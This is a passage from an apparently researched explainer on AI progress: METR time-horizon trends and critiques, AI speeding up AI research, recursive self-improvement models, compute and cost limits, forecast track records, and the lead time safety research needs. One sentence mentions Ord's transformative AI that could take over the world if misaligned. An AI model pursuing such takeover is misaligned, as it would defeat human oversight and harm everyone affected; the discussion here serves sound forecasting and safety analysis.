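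h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. The fitted curve put the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the inflection point of reasoning ability at 6 June 2026.

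Growth can be exponential overall even if each technology behind it eventually slows down. Suppose three techniques each multiply the length of task that AI can complete by ten before levelling off, and each takes over as the one before it slows. Together they multiply task length by 1,000, along a fairly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Growth then stops unless a fourth technique arrives. Kurzweil started from the same idea but expected a new technology to arrive each time an old one slowed.

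The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off, so results from after that date would be a straightforward test of the two. Before then, both were too low. Extending the 207-day trend from o3 gives a task length of about 7 hours for May 2026, when METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Newsroom America reported continued growth in November, which also counts against a plateau in mid-2026, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

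Fitting more curves to the same time horizons won't show whether another technique as powerful as reasoning is coming. Ge and colleagues say this and leave the question to people who know the technology.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal rises on METR's chart.

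In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. This curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a typical 3-minute one.

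They checked this by fitting the curves without certain groups of related tasks, then predicting success on those groups. Their curves did better than a standard logistic curve on all 12 measures, but the improvement was concentrated in systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

A small gain in ability can therefore move a system quickly across the flat stretch, so someone who sees a horizon jump from 4 minutes to 15 might mistake a small improvement for a large one. The effect is smaller over the whole chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so plotting ability instead of time would have given nearly the same line.

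The statisticians do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. They mainly warn that horizons could misrepresent progress on longer tasks. If difficulty again rises slowly with task length between, say, 30 and 300 hours, horizons would rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, AI would seem to stall while it was still improving. METR will have to check how difficulty changes each time it adds longer tasks.

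### Whose hours?

The length of a task depends on who does it. METR found that, on a small set of real changes to its own software, contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' performance was consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

If the same ratio held for all METR's tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. METR accepts that its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs in an ordinary job. It recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in 2 hours.

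In *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample was small for its purpose. The times for the longer tasks in the 2025 paper came from 286 successful attempts out of 558. METR says the people who attempted the tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may be faster than typical programmers.

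Excluding failed attempts from the average adds another bias. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer, or running out of time after eight hours. Slow workers were therefore more likely to be excluded, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The contractors' lack of experience with the code has the opposite effect, making tasks look longer, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

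Errors of this kind matter less for the doubling time. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would also be ten times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. At the long-run rate, AI would reach any given horizon about 23 months later than the chart shows.

Errors that vary with task length change the slope. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for which engineers estimated how long a human would take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that set, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The engineers' estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep.

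METR now relies on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks, so its recent doubling times could have the same problem. If those estimates were twice as long as they should be, the newest horizons would be too long by up to one doubling. The horizon doubled roughly eight times between the start of 2024 and late 2025, so removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 100. Growth would still be exponential and faster than before 2024.

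### Tidy tasks and real work

The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each comes with complete instructions and an automatic test of success. Witkin calls many of them extremely unrealistic and points to differences that METR itself had listed. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have lasting consequences.

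Automatic scoring may also exaggerate the trend, because progress may be slower on work that a computer cannot easily check. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own measures.

METR tested the objection by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other subjects, though the horizons differed greatly between subjects.

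These results are only a partial answer, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison leaves out the work that critics care about most. When METR had people judge the agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. Code can pass every test and still be too confusing or badly documented for a team to use.

The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that a model with a very long time horizon in programming can do poorly at other work, but they cover only two tasks and don't show how fast models' judgement is improving.

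In the same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the tasks models could handle there were much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

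Naam's evidence is more direct evidence about real work than a benchmark can give, but people choose which tasks to give an AI. If they give it harder tasks as models improve, the success rate at a given length can stay flat while the models get better. Four months is also a short period, and Anthropic has not released comparable data. The evidence counts strongly against the claim that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do any 12-hour job. It is weaker evidence about the long-run growth rate. Measuring that would take several years of records on similar work.

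## Will AI progress speed up or slow down, and how good are the forecasts?

AI already speeds up AI research, and the best outside estimate is that the pace of progress at one leading company has nearly doubled. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, even though research gets harder and chips, power, money and data are limited. Forecasters have tried to predict the outcome since the 1950s and have made large errors in both directions.

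### A model of self-acceleration

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not specify how fast it would happen. A simple equation does:

dA/dt = A^k

A is the level of AI technology, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The exponent k describes how strongly the present level of AI affects further progress. If A doubles, dA/dt is multiplied by 2^k. The table shows three cases that start at A = 1.

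| Time | k = 1/2 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | No value |

With k = 1/2, AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage in each period. With k = 1, growth is exponential. With k = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the value becomes infinite at t = 1. For any k above 1, the value becomes infinite at t = 1/(k − 1), which is t = 10 when k = 1.1.

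Two opposing effects determine k. Better AI can do more of the research, which raises k, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured the second effect by comparing growth in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and they saw the same pattern in farming and the US economy as a whole. If steady exponential growth requires ever more researchers, a fixed number would produce slowing growth, and k would be below 1.

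AI could change this by supplying the extra researchers. In one model that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines, AI can do research as well as people, and A is the efficiency of AI software. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. The exponent is then:

k = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time. It is at most 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, k is 1.2 and growth is explosive. If β is 0.8, k is 0.8 and growth gradually slows.

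The equation assumes that every improvement helps immediately, which makes infinite growth look easier than it is. But developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. If each round takes six months, ten rounds take five years, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be extremely fast, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the length of each round shrinks towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts that very rapid growth will end when developers can no longer shorten the rounds.

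The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure A. If A grows exponentially, k is 1, but if people measure the same progress by the logarithm of A, k is 0. Software efficiency is a good choice for A because it is based on a count of computing operations, whereas intelligence has no natural unit.

### How much AI research AI already does

Most of the evidence about AI's part in AI research is self-reported by AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

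Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still says it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

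AI has improved rapidly on narrow tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, this copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI may therefore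 be useful for catching researchers' mistakes without having better judgement overall.

A broader measure followed in September 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share was below 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. The scale has six levels:

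- At AL0, AI plays no part.
- At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, it works without people.

More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which has also rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5. Anthropic used its own models to make its ratings, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The 26% is also a share of work rather than of progress, so it does not mean that research runs 26% faster.

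OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

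OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of AI during 2026. According to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's daily AI use cost almost nothing in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. However, these spending figures don't measure how much researchers gain from using AI.

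Outside tests suggest that AI still struggles once people have made the easy improvements. One test, by METR, uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's count, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It then had six AI models try to improve the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend. According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

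This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is very useful while there is low-hanging fruit. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up came from starting code that left plenty of room for improvement, whereas METR's estimate implies that people had already put thousands of hours into the speedrun.

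### Has progress become faster?

Writing more code does not speed up progress by the same amount, because the slowest part of the work limits the whole. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project then takes 28% as long as before, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the first 80% took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

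In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration.

METR published the strongest evidence of a speed-up in November 2026. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main results. METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range was 1.3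 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research and found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is compatible with the system card, since it is just below two and one year of faster progress may not count as "sustained". But the estimate makes the system card less reassuring than it seemed in September. METR found that Claude was still mainly an assistant, with signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

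The estimate has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The study also covers only one company. Epoch's index of the best public models rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024, and only two models from late 2026 are clearly above that line. Anthropic may have doubled its own pace while partly catching up with competitors.

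Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that an acceleration is visible in real work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he interpreted OpenAI's data on its own research tasks as showing no improvement. His evidence is a good reason not to treat heavy use of AI as proof of faster research. Like his comparison of time horizons, it is less informative about how fast the models themselves improve, which METR measured more directly.

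### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A one-time doubling of pace would matter, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The nine economists found that this happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

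r × e × c > 1

The first, r, is the percentage growth in software efficiency from each 1% growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that both have tripled each year. The second, e, is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds to research effort. The third, c, is how strongly more efficient software raises the index. They put c at about 6.5, which means that a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points. The condition becomes:

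1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

An extra index point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, seven points would roughly triple research effort, enough to triple efficiency again in the same time. Below that rate, each tripling would take longer than the last unless people added more researchers or chips.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models, released in 2025 and 2026, that were 16 index points apart. They assumed that the older model gave researchers no benefit and that the newer generation gave the fourfold gain reported in the survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

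The calculation depends on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. This would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But if the real gain was only twofold, the top of the range in another METR survey of technical workers, it comes to 4.4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average, and the benefit per point has probably risen as models have taken over more of the work.

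Two of the paper's authors therefore treat the result as preliminary. In a note for METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The acceleration could also be real but limited to some fields. AI might become very good at improving algorithms and solving other problems whose solutions computers can check, while progress in medicine or management stays slow. Or the acceleration might come in spurts. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, improving that program can at most double its speed, and researchers then have to find gains elsewhere.

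### Chips, power, money and data

Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI helps a company design ten times as many experiments, the company still needs the chips to run them. Economists have tried to measure how much extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but the results were inconclusive.

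Some better algorithms also help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A (algorithms) is 5 and T (compute) is 10, C (capability) is 50. Raising A to 10 doubles C to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. If real algorithms behave even partly like this, automated research cannot get far ahead of the supply of chips.

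In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is about 400 times the compute used for Grok 4 in 2025. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest run would reach that size in 2029. Local opposition could slow growth sooner. Residents helped stop at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *Economist* figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

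Money sets a firmer limit, because the cost of training has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. If a training run costs $1 billion now, at that rate the cost would reach $150 billion in four years and exceed the yearly output of the United States in eight to nine years. Growth in spending must slow well before then. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, which pays for some of the increase, but investors still provide most of the money.

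If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. It would double about every 20 months instead of every five. Progress would slow unless better algorithms made up the difference.

Data is the least certain limit. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train models on AI-written text, or on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer marks, and they can use AI to help produce more of both. This works less well for skills that a computer can't check. Filtering bad text out of the training data has also helped a great deal, but a company can get most of that benefit only once.

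### Predictions that came too early

Some of the founders of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost 30 years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky later disputed the quotation, but even his 1967 forecast was too early by decades.

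The Singularity Institute's forecast was also too early. In its early years, the institute estimated on its website that its own AI would probably surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010. The institute never built such a system, and nobody else had by 2020.

A more recent forecast was also too early, but by much less. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI that outperforms the best programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, according to Shimabukuro (2026). At that pace, the programming milestone would move to about March 2028 and superintelligence to mid-2029. These dates are rough, because nearly all the acceleration in the scenario comes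 in the part the authors could not yet grade.

Anthropic's forecast also looks too early. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this definition and explains why its author was sceptical of the forecast. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers were still using Claude mainly as an assistant.

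### Predictions that came too late

Since about 2020, forecasters have instead often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, about several benchmarks. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this about a 9% chance and the superforecasters about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

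FRI now surveys a standing panel of experts. It reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on the panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

The pace of progress has also surprised specialists who follow the measurements closely. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra then wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

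She also suggested that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. A month-long software project is mostly made up of shorter pieces that a team can divide up, so an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage far larger projects. Cotra's numerical forecast could then come true without an equally large jump in ability.

The early and late errors mostly concern different things. Simon, Minsky and the Singularity Institute predicted machines that could replace or surpass people in every area, while the later forecasters underestimated scores on particular tests. AI can pass a difficult test long before it can do the jobs the test was meant to represent, so both kinds of error can continue at once. Repeated, surprisingly good test results are therefore a stronger reason to expect more such results than to expect AGI sooner.

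### What the current dates mean

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at major AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the survey published in 2026. The largest shift, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were held about a year apart. ChatGPT was released between them.

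The table compares these surveys with other forecasts made in 2026. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. The FRI figures come from its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. OpenAI's date is a target, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so neither OpenAI nor Clark is a disinterested forecaster.

| Source | Date | What has to exist by then |
|---|---|---|
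| OpenAI | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
| Metaculus | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a conversation test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game |
| Clark | 60% chance by the end of 2028 | AI that could build its own successor without people |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | AI that passes a two-hour conversation test and exams in many subjects, writes programs, and assembles a model car |
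| AI Impacts | 2042 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| FRI superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| FRI experts | 2050, if before 2100 | The same |

Clark's reasons are in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), which argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours and are within reach of recent models. The argument is weakest for the rest of the work, because choosing which problems to work on may take little time but decide most of the progress.

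Different definitions explain only part of the spread. FRI's definition excludes physical jobs, so it should be easier to meet than AI Impacts', yet FRI's dates are later. The forecasters must therefore disagree about AI itself, or about how long it takes to go from passing tests to doing whole jobs. FRI's dates also leave out the people who expect no AGI this century. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists before 2100.

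Metaculus forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. In 2020 its forecasters thought the stronger kind of AI in the table was decades away. By the end of 2024, their median had fallen to about 2031, but by July 2026 it had moved back to October 2032, even though scores on many benchmarks had risen faster than experts expected. The model car task may be part of the reason, since it needs a capable robot, which progress in software does little to bring closer. The weaker question depends on a conversation test like one from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019, so AI might have the required ability for some time before anyone arranges a test that counts.

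## Does faster progress make safety work more urgent?

Faster AI progress makes safety work more urgent if it leaves less time than the work needs. Work is urgent when delaying it would greatly reduce its value. Safety projects can take months or decades, so a change in the pace of AI progress matters a great deal for some and hardly at all for others.

### The lead-time argument

The case for starting early has three premises:

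1. Some level of AI is dangerous unless people have certain safety results when it arrives.
2. Those results take time to produce and put into use.
3. AI may reach the dangerous level before that time is up.

It also needs a fourth premise, which people often leave unstated: work that starts now will bring the results sooner.

Suppose the dangerous level is 32 times today's level on some measure of capability, or five doublings away. Capability would reach that level in 35 months if it doubled every 7 months, and in 20 months if it doubled every 4. A 36-month research programme that starts today would finish 1 month late in the first case and 16 months late in the second.

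If the dangerous level is M times today's, d is the doubling time and L is the lead time, the programme's margin is:

margin = d · log2(M) − L

The table gives the margin of the 36-month programme for four possible levels.

| Dangerous level | Doublings away | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times today's | 2 | 22 months late | 28 months late |
| 32 times | 5 | 1 month late | 16 months late |
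| 128 times | 7 | 13 months early | 8 months late |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 34 months early | 4 months early |

Very fast progress can make a long project useless. If the dangerous level is between about 35 and 512 times today's, this programme finishes in time at the slower rate but not at the faster one. Above that range it finishes in time at either rate, and below it the programme is late at both, so people would need a shorter project.

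The multiples in the table are invented. Nobody knows what level of capability would be dangerous, or whether it can be identified by task length or any other single measure. But on an exponential curve, even a large error in estimating that level only slightly changes the date AI reaches it. If the true level is twice as high as people thought, AI reaches it one doubling later.

The urgency of safety work depends on how much time is left and how long the work takes, so showing that progress is exponential does not by itself show that the work is urgent. If AI improved in a straight line and reached the dangerous level in 20 months, the programme would still be 16 months late. Exponential growth of 2% a year, by contrast, takes about 175 years to produce five doublings.

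The chance of early arrival matters as well as the median forecast. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for "transformative AI". He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years. He puts the chance within 5 years at about 1 in 5.

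If transformative AI is the dangerous level, a three-year programme that starts now has a 10% chance of finishing too late. Starting in two years raises the chance to 20%, even though the median forecast is 12 years away. A forecaster with the same median who was sure that transformative AI would not arrive before 2034 would see no added risk in waiting two years.

Learning from human preferences is an example of how long safety research can take to reach products. Christiano and his colleagues published the method in 2017, and OpenAI's results with InstructGPT supported its general use in 2022. Five years is about 9 doublings at 7 months each, or 15 at 4 months each. Some of that time passed while language models were becoming good enough to benefit from the method. The method also had commercial value, so other safety results may take longer to reach products.

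AI might also shorten the lead time by helping with safety research. Suppose that 24 months of the programme are research that AI can make twice as fast, and the other 12 are testing and installation that it can't speed up. The programme then takes 24 months instead of 36, which meets the 35-month deadline but not the 20-month one.

### Why a warning may come too late

A system that is one doubling short of the dangerous level is only halfway there. In the example, AI would reach that halfway point, 16 times today's level, 7 months before the dangerous level on the slower trend and 4 months before it on the faster one. To finish in time, a 36-month programme would have to start when AI was at about 3% of the dangerous level on the slower trend, or 0.2% on the faster one.

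The shape of the curve matters. If AI went from 1 to 32 in a straight line over 35 months, it would pass the halfway point with 18 months left, instead of the 7 months left if it doubled every 7 months.

The late warning is a problem mainly for people who judge the danger by AI's current abilities. Someone who counts doublings would see that AI had completed four of the five by the same halfway point. But they would have to trust that the trend will continue and have some idea where the danger begins, and others may reject both the trend and the estimate.

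Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, added a social reason to expect late action. People check whether others are worried, while everyone is trying to look calm. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

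Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. Someone who sees smoke under a door has better evidence of a fire than someone who only hears an alarm. But an alarm gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected that people would be able to dispute every sign of AGI short of AGI itself.

He gave examples of experts who failed to foresee their own breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less about how close a breakthrough is.

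Researchers also tend to judge how hard future work will be by how hard it is with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated that a computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week almost anything that neural networks could do at all in 2012.

To test how far ahead experts could see, he once questioned a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them suggested putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on the schemas jumped unexpectedly a few months later, though not to 80%.

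Yudkowsky argued that experts say "fifty years" both when a breakthrough is fifty years away and when it is two years away, so their confidence tells us little. Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and Simon and Minsky made equally large errors in the other direction. This does not defeat his argument, because he did not claim that a confident denial means a breakthrough is near.

Events since 2017 partly support him. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as milestones that people had proposed as signs that AGI was close. AI has passed them without wide agreement that AGI was close. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best existing AI should count as AGI. He would use a stricter standard but accepts that the matter is already debatable.

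However, opinion has changed a great deal without an alarm. Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2024. METR's time horizons provide a public measure of AI progress that did not exist in 2017, although the longest readings have become unreliable. People can evidently respond to signs that are open to dispute, but they may not respond early enough.

### Overpopulation on Mars

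When Andrew Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, he was mainly attacking premise 3. If dangerous AI is generations away, a programme that takes a few years does not have to start now. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell replied that people were already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable, and that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

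A second reply, which Yudkowsky attributes to Russell, is that if we detected a spaceship and knew that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Thirty years leaves time to wait only if the preparations take much less than that, and Yudkowsky added that anyone who wanted to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to begin.

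In the alien example, the landing is certain and everyone knows the date. When Ng spoke in 2015, nobody knew whether or when AGI would arrive, and a small chance of a distant danger justifies less work than a certain danger does. Russell's replies show that distance alone is a poor reason to do nothing, but they do not establish how much work is justified.

The disagreement about dates has since narrowed. Drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, Ord writes that before ChatGPT, people with "long timelines" saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years. Many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ord's example of a forecaster with long timelines is Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Even on that forecast, a research field that takes twenty years to mature would have to begin now to be ready in time.

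Another objection to premise 3 is that every exponential eventually flattens. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts this but points out that the curve could flatten long after AI has become dangerous. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted plateaus too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasts kept showing growth in solar power stalling, but both trends continued.

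The essay proposes a rule for people who know nothing about what drives a trend: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted t years, its chance of lasting at least s more is:

t / (t + s)

If we date rapid AI progress from 2019, then t = 7, and rapid progress has a 22% chance of ending within two years. In the worked example, five doublings take 20 months on the faster trend and 35 months on the slower one. Rapid progress has about an 81% chance of lasting another 20 months and a 71% chance of lasting another 35.

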